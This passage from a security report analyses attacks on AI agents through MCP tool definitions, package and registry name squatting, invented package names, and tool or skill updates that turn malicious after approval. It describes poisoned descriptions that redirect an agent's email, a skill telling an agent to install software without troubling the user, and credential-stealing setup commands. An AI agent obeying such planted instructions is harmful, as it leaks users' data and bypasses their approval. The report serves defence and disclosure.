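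The rejections have some merit. A general-purpose library cannot determine whether a user wants a tool to read files before it acts. A malicious server that runs on the user's own machine may also be able to read the SSH key without going through the model. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) lists several checks that MCP leaves out, such as whether a host may use a given server and how sensitive the data it receives may be. It treats these omissions as a choice of scope, not as bugs.

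But the argument that users have already trusted the server goes too far, because someone who trusts a remote server to convert currencies has not agreed to let its provider redirect their email. Without the model's help, that server would have no access to the email account. Under the protocol's own guidance on tool annotations, clients must also distrust these hints by default and should decide how far to rely on them based on what they know about the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

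Microsoft's public advice is more cautious than its reply about AutoGen. In June, Microsoft (2026) warned customers about poisoned descriptions, using the example of a finance team whose agent checks bank details through an outside server. The team approves the server without a separate security review, and a developer later changes its description. Microsoft can consistently warn about this risk without accepting that AutoGen has a flaw. Still, a developer who relies on the AutoGen documentation might assume that someone else has already established the trust it describes.

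### Limits that hosts can set at run time

The host is well placed to prevent shadowing because it assembles the context and sees each call before it is sent. Its most direct protection is to keep servers apart. For example, it can run an untrusted server's tools in a separate agent that has no access to email or private files, so the poisoned description never enters the context in which the model writes an email. Acharya and Gupta include such isolation among four security properties that an MCP system should guarantee.

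Keeping servers in separate contexts is less convenient, because many useful tasks combine several servers. An agent that looks up a supplier and then emails that supplier has to move information from one context to the other. Any free text it passes on can also contain hidden commands. Passing only a number or a value from a fixed list is safer, but it suits fewer tasks.

A host can also restrict where data goes. Microsoft's *MCP03* recommends firewall rules that let servers contact only approved destinations. These rules would have blocked the web requests to the receiving server in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment. They would not stop an agent from putting a secret into a call to a remote malicious server, because the user has already approved that server. They also would not stop an email to the wrong person, because it travels through the approved email service.

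For those cases, the host has to check the contents of each call. It could require that an email's recipients come from the user's request or address book, or refuse to send anything from a private file to an outside server. MCP has no standard field for how sensitive a piece of data is or which data a server may receive, so the host has to maintain its own labels for both. Checks based on such labels were the most effective defence in Li and colleagues' tests of A2M.

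Showing the user a dialog with every input before a tool call runs also helps. A user might notice a strange email address in a short message, but is less likely to spot a key inside a long block of text or to read every dialog in a task with dozens of calls.

Automated checks avoid that burden but sometimes block legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a defence that uses a small trained model to look for risky tool calls. Across ten models and 12 types of attack, most of which went beyond hidden commands in descriptions, the average attack success rate fell from 40% to 29%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 57% to 49%. For GPT-5, the attack success rate fell by only 4 points, while task completion fell by 14.

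A host can also add its own warning to the context. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) tested a label that required the agent to inspect a tool's code before calling it and to refuse if it couldn't. The share of trials in which the agent went along with a malicious tool fell from 90.6% to 9.4%. It rose to 61.7% when the attacker had also planted a false memory that the user had approved the tool. Adding a note that stored memories were unverified lowered it to 4.4%. Han regards such labels as a supplement to permissions and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. The tools in these tests had innocent descriptions and harmful code, so the label worked by affecting the agent's decision to call them, but a poisoned description can redirect another server's tool without its own tool being called.

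## Name squatting, from package registries to tool registries

A poisoned tool definition can affect an agent only after someone connects the server that supplies it. An attacker can get people to connect a server by giving it a name they mistake for a trusted company's. Programmers have faced the same problem for about a decade in package registries, the directories from which they download ready-made code. The best known are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews first uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). A package usually runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, so installing the wrong one can be enough to expose passwords or keys.

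### Four ways to imitate a package

Typosquatting relies on a small difference in spelling. On RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, an attacker published `atlas-client` next to the established `atlas_client`. According to lecture slides from ldklab, the imitation redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attacker's wallet.

Other attackers add a plausible word to a known name. The npm package `playwright-test-plugin` sounds like an extension of Playwright, Microsoft's software for controlling a web browser from code. It stole tokens and credentials, according to GitLab's *Malicious code in playwright-test-plugin (npm)*. Victims could install it without mistyping anything, because such a plugin could easily have existed.

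A missing scope can also mislead people. On npm, an organisation can own a scope, a prefix such as `@azure/` under which only it can publish. The same package name without the prefix may still be available. In March 2022, the security company JFrog reported more than 200 malicious packages that copied names from Microsoft's `@azure` scope and dropped the prefix, such as `core-tracing` for `@azure/core-tracing`.

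Dependency confusion attacks copy a package's exact name. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on a public registry, some package managers will fetch the public one. In 2021, security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed that this method had worked against more than 35 large companies, which paid $130,000 in rewards for the reports, according to Sonatype's *Why are Dependency Confusion Attacks Not Going Away?*.

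A company can prevent dependency confusion by configuring its package manager to take internal names only from the private registry. According to SLSA (2024), a project that sets security standards for software supply chains, typosquatting has no equally simple fix. Someone has to notice the mistake when a developer adds the package. Showing the developer download counts and asking for confirmation may help, but people who are tired or in a hurry misread such details.

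### How often people take the wrong package

In 2016, Nikolai Tschacher, then a student at the University of Hamburg, uploaded more than 200 harmless packages to npm, PyPI and RubyGems under misspelled or otherwise confusing names. Each package sent a notification when someone installed it. Over several months, he received about 45,000 notifications from more than 17,000 internet addresses. For at least 43.6% of those addresses, the code ran with administrator rights, so a malicious package could have taken over the whole machine.

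Later research found that misspelling was only part of the problem. Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*, sorted more than 1,200 documented attacks into 13 kinds of name confusion. Many of these depend on meaning, for example when an attacker reorders the words in a name or replaces one with a related word. One example, the package `mllearnlib`, resembled both `learnlib` and `mllearn` and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Existing tools missed the large majority of the confusable pairs that Neupane and colleagues found when they searched the whole npm catalogue.

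The balance seems to have shifted further since then. The software company Sonatype examined 4,309 malicious packages and found that 91% used plausible variants of known names and 9% used misspellings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation*. The two shares total 100%, so the sample probably excludes malicious packages that imitated nothing. Attackers may have moved away from misspellings because registries got better at blocking misspelled packages.

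Since 2017, npm has rejected a new unscoped name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation. PyPI ignores capitalization, treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as interchangeable, and keeps a list of prohibited names. Either registry's rules would have stopped `atlas-client`. Rust's registry, crates.io, uses a detector called typomania, according to *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025).

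Another option is to check package names on the developer's computer. *SpellBound* (2020) describes a tool that intercepts each installation and checks whether the package is unpopular and has a name similar to a popular one. If so, it warns the developer before downloading anything and suggests the likely intended name, such as `lodash` for `loadsh`. The check made installation 2.5% slower and would have affected less than 1% of weekly downloads. Warnings are rare because most developers want popular packages, which never trigger one.

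More recent detectors also compare package scopes and the meanings of names. *TypoSmart* (2025) presents one that helped find 630 confirmed attacks in production use. Comparing meanings is practical for this detector because it looks for names that imitate one particular package.

### Names that language models invent

Attackers can also get names from language models, which sometimes recommend nonexistent packages when writing code. In an attack known as slopsquatting, the attacker registers one of these invented names and waits for users to install the package.

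Spracklen and colleagues analyzed 576,000 code samples from 16 models in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, was also in this range, far below the earlier open-source average.

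All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registers one of these could reach customers of four AI companies. Churilov estimates that generating a comparable list costs about $1,160 in model fees, and registration is free. The study may understate how often models invent names, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and may have been in the newer models' training data. But it also excluded agents that can look up a package before recommending it, and those agents should invent fewer names.

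Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public during that period, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. Of the 104 names on the list, 1 was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% in each group. The groups were small, so the main test could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

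How often models invent package names depends heavily on the prompt. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer. These models invented names in 0% to 10% of cases on routine coding tasks, but in 40% to 73% when the prompt was designed to elicit invented names. Raj and Sahu first check whether PyPI lists the package. That check stops working as soon as an attacker registers the name, so they add a classifier that examines the name and the package's details.

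Invented package names have already spread through skills, the instruction folders that agents load on demand. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the npm name `react-codeshift`, which a language model had apparently blended from the real packages `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a batch of 47 machine-written skills from October 2025. People copied those skills until 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to run the package. After an initial burst of automated downloads, the empty package was downloaded one to four times a day. Eriksen attributes these daily downloads to agents following the skills, although download counts can't distinguish an agent from a person.

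The same mistake can affect MCP servers, because many hosts start a local server by downloading and running a package. Two volunteers therefore began reserving likely PyPI names that start with `mcp-`, as they explained in the forum discussion *Slopsquatting for the common good*. One reply told them to ask PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead. Another argued that people who code with language models, not PyPI, were responsible for invented names.

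### Misheard names in Amazon's Alexa store

The closest precedent for squatting on agent tools comes from voice assistants. Amazon's Alexa opens third-party apps, which Amazon calls skills, when a user says their names. These skills are unrelated to the instruction folders of the same name. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues played Alexa 11,460 recordings of single English words. Alexa made some errors consistently across repeated trials, such as hearing "coal" as "call".

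An attacker can exploit such an error by registering an app under the name Alexa tends to hear. The researchers tested this with pairs of apps they built in a private developer environment. In 25 of 27 pairs, Alexa opened the impostor at least once when asked for the other app.

Unlike a person who accidentally types `loadsh`, these users had said the correct name. The software that matched their request to an app made the error, and did so predictably enough for an attacker to exploit. A language model that chooses tools has a similar role, but it matches the meaning of a request instead of the sound of a name.

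### Package, server and tool

An attacker can imitate an agent tool at three levels, and different parties make the mistake at each one.

| Level | What the attacker imitates | Who makes the mistake | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | The name of the code that runs a local server | A developer, or an agent that writes or follows an install command | At installation |
| Server | A company's name or its entry in a registry | A user or an administrator | When connecting the server |
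| Tool | The name and description in a tool definition | The host or the model | Potentially on every request |

An attack that starts in a package registry can reach an agent's tools. In February 2026, the security company Socket disclosed a worm that spread through at least 19 typosquatted packages, including `suport-color`, an imitation of the popular `supports-color`. According to PolicyLayer's *Typosquatting MCP Servers*, these packages installed a rogue MCP server in hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor to collect credentials. The victims wanted an ordinary code package and may not have been looking for an MCP server.

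An imitation can also work properly for a while. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* describes one that did, postmark-mcp, which copied an email company's server. Removing an imitation may not keep it away. Snyk (2026) reported that a malicious skill called `clawdhub` soon returned as `clawdhub1` after it was removed.

### When two servers offer the same tool name

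At the tool level, an attacker can give a malicious tool exactly the same name as a legitimate one, because MCP requires names to be unique only within a server. If two connected servers both offer `authorize_payment`, the host needs a rule for deciding which one receives the call.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) tested several such rules in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*. They connected a client they had built to a genuine payment server and a malicious one whose tool had the same name. The task was to make a payment through the official, bank-approved tool. The malicious server returned a realistic "approved" message and logged the call.

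| How the client chose | Condition | Calls to the wrong provider |
|---|---|---|
| First server in the configuration | Genuine server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| | Malicious server listed first | 100 of 100 |
| First server in a registry folder | File names put the genuine server first | 0 of 100 |
| | File names put the malicious server first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match between task and description | Only the genuine tool had wording that suggested trust | 0 of 100 |
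| | Only the malicious tool had it | 100 of 100 |
| | Identical descriptions, tie broken at random | 52 of 100 |

These figures don't indicate how often real hosts call the wrong provider, because the researchers wrote the client and its rules themselves. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so repeating it 100 times adds no information, and 52 of 100 is about what a coin toss would produce. The experiment is still useful because it shows what an attacker can control under each rule. A provider may be able to choose a file name that sorts early, and it can always write "official" in its own description.

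A host can avoid the ambiguity by refusing duplicate names, as the framework Pydantic AI does. But a malicious server could then disable a legitimate tool by offering another with the same name. The prefixes that the MCP specification recommends keep both tools available under different names, such as `mybank_authorize_payment` and `quickpay_authorize_payment`.

The prefixes work best if they come from labels the user assigned when connecting the servers. Even then, the model has to decide which provider the user meant. For payments, a host could let the user choose a provider in advance and keep other servers' payment tools out of the model's context.

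### UpGuard's study of MCP server names

In April 2026, the security company UpGuard (2026) published a study of name confusion among MCP servers. The company collected 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from public GitHub repositories. Some server names in these files were slight variations on others. Most of these variants differed only in capitalization, but a few had missing or swapped characters typical of typing errors.

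These errors fall short of proving that MCP users are vulnerable to typosquatting, though UpGuard treats them as proof. In Claude Code, a server's name is a label that the user assigns, and the package or web address that the host contacts is a separate entry, so a user who misspells the label may still connect to the right server. The files show that people mistype server names, but not that anyone installed an impostor as a result. The study also gives no overall rate of misspelling.

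UpGuard's survey of four registries is more informative.

| Registry | Servers listed | How users can recognise an official server |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP Registry | 57 | It lists only official servers from established providers |
| Official MCP Registry | About 1,000 | No "verified" label; the namespace gives a hint |
| Smithery | More than 3,500 | An "official" badge, on 8% of a sample of 847 |
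| MCP.so | More than 17,000 | "Official" and "featured" labels with vague criteria |

The 8% is about 68 of the 847 servers in the sample. Independent developers also publish original tools, so a server without a badge is not necessarily an impostor. Because badges are this rare, a missing one gives users little reason to be suspicious.

UpGuard then took 43 brand names, such as GitHub and Tableau, from verified servers and searched for them among the unverified ones. For each official server, it found between 3 and 15 others that used the same brand name. These made up 10% to 16% of all servers in the registries studied. UpGuard calls them lookalikes, but its search only matched keywords, and the developer of an independent GitHub connector has good reason to put GitHub in its name. UpGuard did not report how many of the servers were malicious.

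People choose unofficial servers, according to the usage data. One search for HubSpot, a marketing software provider, returned nine remote servers, all receiving traffic, but only one came from HubSpot. On Smithery, the most used GitHub server ran code from the account of a user called GigaChatTester, although GitHub's own server appeared in the same list. Anyone who took over that account could have changed what the server did for all its users.

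UpGuard also sees no perfect way to handle capital letters. If registries treat names as case-sensitive, `hubspot` and `HubSpot` can belong to different providers, but software that ignores case may treat two servers as one. PyPI avoids most of this problem by comparing normalised names at registration and refusing any that match an existing project. An MCP registry could do the same for its own entries, but it could not stop someone from registering the name in another registry.

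### What happened with playwright-mcp

MCP Security Standard's *MCP-SUPPLY-02 — Trusted Package Sources and Registry Verification* describes `playwright-mcp` as a typosquatting attack on Microsoft's `@playwright/mcp` and reports that it was downloaded 17,000 times in one week. It cites a November 2025 post by the company Noma Security. NHI Mgmt Group's *MCP security blind spots are expanding agentic AI attack surfaces*, a detailed summary of Noma's findings, discusses typosquatting but does not mention Playwright or the download figure.

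The package records contradict the accusation of imitation. DepScope's *playwright-mcp* dates the package's first publication to 12 March 2025 at 10:00 UTC. Microsoft's package followed more than 14 hours later, at 00:36 the next day, according to DepScope's *@playwright/mcp*. The earlier package is a working browser tool by a named developer, with its own features for recording a user's clicks and writing tests, according to npm's *playwright-mcp*. Snyk's *playwright-mcp vulnerabilities* lists no known vulnerabilities in any version.

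The recorded downloads are also much lower. The npm entry showed 733 a week in May 2025, Snyk later calculated an average of 2,365 a week over the preceding year, and DepScope reported 5,943 a week in 2026. These figures don't rule out a single week with 17,000 downloads, which would have raised a yearly average by only about 330 a week, but no public measurement supports the claim.

The name `playwright-mcp` is confusing even without an attacker. Microsoft uses it for its GitHub repository, and it installs Microsoft's server on Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on Macs, according to Homebrew's *playwright-mcp*. Someone who learns the name there and uses it on npm gets another developer's code. A label may not clear this up, since Glama's *Alternatives to playwright-mcp* marks the independent project as "Verified".

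This confusion seems to affect only a small share of users. DepScope lists about 6.2 million downloads a week for Microsoft's package in June 2026, but ecosyste.ms' *@playwright/mcp* lists about 6.2 million a month that spring. The independent package has between 0.1% and 0.4% as many downloads as Microsoft's, depending on the source, and some of its users presumably want it.

The standard that makes the accusation also shows how easily a name check can fail. Its sample script compares a new package with a list of official names and issues a warning if their similarity is between 0.8 and 1. The similarity is

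$$\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two names. The list gives Microsoft's package as `@microsoft/playwright-mcp`, which is the wrong name. All 14 characters of `playwright-mcp` match part of this 25-character name, so the similarity is 28/39, or 0.72. The script therefore raises no alarm about the package that the standard warns against. With the correct name, `@playwright/mcp`, the similarity would have been 26/29, or 0.90, and the script would have flagged it.

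### When the agent matches meaning

Even with a correct list, a check of this kind looks only at spelling. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one name into another. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of name $a$ and the first $j$ characters of name $b$. A program fills in a table of these values with the rule

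$$d(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} d(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(delete a character)}\\ d(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(insert one)}\\ d(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(keep or replace one)}\end{cases}$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The table starts with $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$, because turning a name into nothing takes one deletion per character.

Suppose a registry protects the tide-table tool `tide_times` by flagging every new name within a distance of 2 of it. Three other providers submit tools, and a user asks when high tide will be in Brest tomorrow. The similarity scores below are invented, and represent an embedding retriever's measure of how closely each description matches the user's request.

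| Tool | Description | Edit distance from `tide_times` | Name check | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tide_times` | Lists high and low tides at a European port on one date | 0 | Protected name | 0.93 |
| `tide_time` | The same text, copied | 1 | Flagged | 0.93 |
| `ride_times` | Lists bus departures from a stop | 1 | Flagged | 0.31 |
| `sea_levels` | Tells you when the sea is highest and lowest at any European port, for any day | 8 | Passed | 0.95 |

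The check correctly flags `tide_time`, but it also flags `ride_times`, a legitimate bus timetable that no agent would use for this request. It passes `sea_levels`, which the retriever ranks above the protected tool. If the provider of `sea_levels` is malicious, the check has missed a more effective attack than `tide_time`.

A higher threshold would not solve this. To catch `sea_levels`, the registry would have to flag names up to a distance of 8. Two ten-character names are at most 10 apart, so nearly every short name would count as an imitation.

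Large registries have this problem at much lower thresholds. Churilov compared the 104 names that all five models had invented with the millions already registered and found that 81 were within a distance of 2 of an existing package. Churilov concluded that a distance of 2 was not very informative and used 1 instead, which still matched 54 names.

If the registry compared descriptions by meaning, it would flag every honest competitor, because tools that do the same job need similar descriptions. Imitation by meaning also differs from name squatting in the strict sense. Someone who publishes an imitation of `lodash` wants users to mistake it for that particular package, whereas the provider of `sea_levels` may never have heard of `tide_times` and makes no false claim about who it is. Whether imitation by meaning is an attack or ordinary competition depends on what the tool does after the agent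 calls it, which the registry can't learn from the tool's name or description.

### What carries over from packages

The lessons from package registries apply most directly to local MCP servers, since many are packages on npm or PyPI. Those registries' name rules and malware removals protect MCP users too. With a remote server, the host connects to a web address and downloads no code, so a package scanner has nothing to examine.

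Scopes carry over as well, but they help only users who know the right scope. They also give attackers another part of the name to imitate, as *TypoSmart* points out for registries whose names have several levels. UpGuard cites an example of an attacker misspelling the scope and publishing `acitons/artifact` in place of `actions/artifact`.

Popularity is less useful for recognising impostors in tool registries than in package registries. SpellBound could rely on download counts because the established packages had been in use for years. In a young registry, a company's genuine server may have few users when an imitation appears. On Smithery, an unofficial GitHub server had more traffic than GitHub's own.

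Warnings are also harder to use with agents. A package manager can interrupt a developer before an install and suggest the correct name. An agent may choose tools dozens of times in one task, often with nobody watching, and a choice based on meaning contains no spelling error to correct.

Invented names, by contrast, are dangerous mainly during installation. If a model makes up a package name, someone may download whatever an attacker has published under that name. If it makes up a tool name during a task, the call normally fails, because the host can send calls only to tools that connected servers have listed.

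A typosquatter reaches only people who make a particular mistake, whereas a tool that imitates the genuine tool's description competes for every request the genuine tool could handle, but only if its server is already connected or the agent searches a catalogue that includes it. An attacker can therefore combine the two methods, using a familiar name to persuade a person to connect the server and a well-matched description to get the agent to call its tools.

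## Updates that change a tool after it was approved

After persuading someone to connect a server, an attacker can keep it working properly while people are examining it and make it harmful once they have stopped. This kind of rug pull exploits a gap that programmers call "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks something once and keeps relying on the result after the thing has changed. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a report from Mindgard, a company that sells AI security products, applies the term to coding agents, where the check happens when the user clicks "trust" and the use happens in every later session.

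### Four routes to a changed tool

| Route | What the user approved | What changes later | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote server returns a new definition | A server at a web address, with the definitions it offered that day | The text the model reads, and often the code behind it | Usually nothing, unless the host compares old and new definitions |
| A package publishes a new version | A package whose current version was harmless | The code on the user's machine, and sometimes the definitions | A higher version number, for anyone who looks |
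| An unchanged skill fetches outside instructions | The skill's files | The web page that those files tell the agent to read | Nothing in the skill itself |
| A project passes to a new owner | The work of the people who ran the project at the time | Who can publish updates | Perhaps a new name in the project's history |

Invariant Labs described the remote route in its April 2025 disclosure. Some hosts ask the user to approve a tool at installation, but the server can replace the tool's description afterwards.

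With a local server, the user often approves a package name rather than a particular file. If the host's settings give no version number, the host may download the newest version the next time it starts the server. Even specifying a version does not guarantee that a tool's behaviour stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their version numbers had not changed, three of them after the researchers reinstalled the same version. Reinstalling a server can bring in newer versions of the packages it depends on, which may explain those three changes. The results are not evidence of malice, but an attacker who controlled one of those packages could change a tool in the same way.

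Skills have a further weakness because they consist largely of instructions, which can tell an agent to read a web page. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide to writing skills, warns that the page can contain instructions of its own and can change after someone has decided to trust the skill.

A new owner inherits a project's name, its users and their earlier approvals. The new owner may have bought the project, taken it over from a tired volunteer or stolen an account. Attackers have repeatedly taken over maintainers' accounts in package registries and released malicious versions. Shared projects can also change hands gradually. Mindgard points out that a contractor who joins in July benefits from the trust a user gave the project in January. The new owner or contributor can then deliver a harmful change through a new definition, package version or web page.

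### The notice that a tool list has changed

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the message `notifications/tools/list_changed` marks a client's stored list of tools as out of date, according to *Notifications*, a page in the protocol's TypeScript SDK documentation. When a developer edits a tool's description through the SDK, the SDK sends this message automatically, and the client requests the list again. The message does not include the old or new description, or a reason for the change.

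Since the July 2026 revision of the protocol, the notice reaches only clients that have opened a subscription and asked for this type of message. Other clients can still receive a new definition when their stored copy of the list expires and they request a fresh one, but they may learn of the change later.

The designers meant the notice to keep lists current. It offers little protection against a dishonest provider because, as the maintainers of the MCP software kit told Shaikh and Montaruli, the provider can choose not to send it. A host that wants to detect a change must itself keep the old definition and compare it with the new one.

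Some hosts do not act on the notice. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a user reports that Cursor's command-line program and Claude Code ignored it until the session restarted. The people in the thread regard this as a defect because it prevents a server from adding tools when they are needed. One of them notes that the specification implies that clients should request a new list but doesn't plainly require it. Ignoring the notice has an accidental security benefit, since the model keeps using the definition it had at the start of the session, but this protection lasts only until the next restart.

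### When hosts ask for approval again

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for new approval when a tool starts to accept more kinds of input, although it could not determine the answer for two. MCP's software development kits pass the new schema to the application without a warning, and Visual Studio Code keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same. Vercel's AI software development kit can flag any change, but only if a developer turns the check on.

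Coding agents have a related problem with project folders, which can contain a file that lists MCP servers and the commands that start them. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI ask the user once whether to trust the folder. Mindgard found that if someone later edits the file so that a familiar server name starts a different program, all three run that program in the next session without asking again.

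Mindgard reported this to the three companies in February 2026, and all of them closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw. Anthropic held that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents, which users should check through their normal code review. OpenAI argued that repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, where people click "yes" without reading. Mindgard replied that these files rarely change, so users would seldom see a prompt, and that a reviewer can easily miss one altered word among forty changed files.

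Other companies have accepted the principle that changes should require new approval. Cursor used to tie approval to a server's name rather than the command behind it. After Check Point Research disclosed the problem in 2025, Cursor released a fix within thirteen days. Visual Studio Code also asks for approval again when the settings for starting a server change. This is compatible with the survey's finding, because a remote server can change its tools without changing the user's settings.

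Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, proposed in April 2025 that hosts show users the original tool descriptions and alert them to any change. How well this would work depends on how often honest providers change their tools.

### How often honest tools change

Tools change often, so a changed definition is poor evidence of an attack. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that follows servers over time, found that providers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its earliest versions and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest ones.

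Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole official MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses between versions. Kraishan counts 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. These percentages exclude servers with a single version. Of all 21,643 servers in the census, about 21% had changed between versions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found a similar share, with 24.8% of servers changing their entry.

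In the changes closest to a rug pull, 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, kept their registry name but moved their web address to a different host. A company that switches cloud providers would do the same, and Kraishan did not contact any of the addresses to see what they now offered. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious finding in a code scan. This is a correlation, and a manual check found that only 56% of the scanner's findings were real.

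Neither study had data on tool definitions, the text that matters most for tool poisoning. The registry stores a short description of each server, but none of its 72,606 version records contains a tool definition.

Ameur and colleagues examined tool definitions by installing 604 releases of 39 server packages and requesting each release's tool list. They found 1,197 cases in which an existing tool's input schema changed between successive releases. In 580 of these, every call that had worked before still worked, so a developer would call the change compatible. But 412 of the 580 also allowed inputs that the old schema had not, and at least 76 of those 412 gave the agent control over something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs.

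Desktop Commander, for example, is a server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. Its command tool originally accepted a command and a time limit. The next version also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. If a user had written rules about safe commands for one shell, those rules may not hold in another. Nothing suggests that the developer meant harm. Changes of this kind were concentrated in a few servers, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is across MCP.

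### postmark-mcp

The best-documented rug pull on an MCP server took two days. The npm package `postmark-mcp` let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. According to Postmark, someone impersonated the company, built trust over 15 versions, and added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. From then on, the server secretly copied every email to an address the user didn't control.

The security company Koi discovered the change. The author had taken the code of Postmark's genuine server from GitHub and published it on npm, where Postmark had not released one. The harmful version added a single line that filled in the blind-copy field. The line was in the server's code, so a host that compared tool definitions would have found no difference. The model called the email tool, received a normal confirmation, and could not detect the extra recipient, while the user could see only that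 the version number had changed.

Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.16 to two days later. These dates make Koi's account less convincing, since it presents the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust, with 15 versions that developers had come to rely on. The package's author produced the long list of versions, which looked like a history of careful maintenance, in about two days.

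Koi sells products that screen packages, but other sources confirm the basic facts. Postmark confirmed the impersonation and the backdoor, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, records that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16. The scale is less certain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those 300 as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day, to estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, gives about 1,643 downloads in total. The two download figures are compatible because the package was available for less than two weeks. But a download can come from an automated system or from one person installing twice, and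 nobody has published a count of victims.

The author deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. This prevented new installations, but copies already running continued to forward email until their users removed them.

### A skill with its instructions elsewhere

In June 2026, the security company AIR published a demonstration of an attack through outside content. It used a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which was described as building a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill contained no harmful instructions. Its instructions were to install Stitch's software by following linked documentation, which was on a domain that AIR owned.

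According to The Hacker News (2026), the link first led to the real Stitch documentation. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. After people installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker's script could have read files.

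*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) shows that the skill used instructions an honest author might write. It told the agent to trust the linked documentation over its own knowledge, because the software was new, and to handle the installation without troubling the user. Together, these instructions let whoever controlled the linked page install software without the user seeing it. Scanners examined only the submitted files, so a reviewer would have had to notice that the page's address did not belong to Google.

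AIR reported that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. No one else has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. Hoppe did confirm from GitHub's public record that the collection had accepted the skill, and found the file still available there in September. Evidence for the method does not depend on AIR's figures, since The Hacker News reports that other researchers have demonstrated the same blind spot and that attackers had used the technique for months.

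### Cloned skills that later stole credentials

A real campaign followed within weeks. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the skills from Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and listed them on skills.sh, a directory run by the software company Vercel. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, reconstructed the following dates from the project's history and archived pages.

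| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers a look-alike domain and GitHub organisation and copies Paperclip's code |
| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still identical to the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds harmful code elsewhere in the copied project |
| 11 July | Harmful setup instructions appear in the skills, which reach the directory's trending list the same day |
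| 30 July | The attacker adds a way to start the malware automatically during installation |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and the project after Zenity's report |

The main file of each skill still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in a separate setup guide that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The command downloaded a program that searched for passwords, cloud credentials and SSH keys, then sent them to the attacker. Some skills contained no harmful command but directed the agent to another skill that led to the guide.

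Copies installed before 11 July were clean and would have become dangerous only through a later update. The six clean days also helped the attacker, because the skills gained installations and a place in the directory while they contained nothing malicious to find. People who installed them later may have taken that popularity as a sign of safety.

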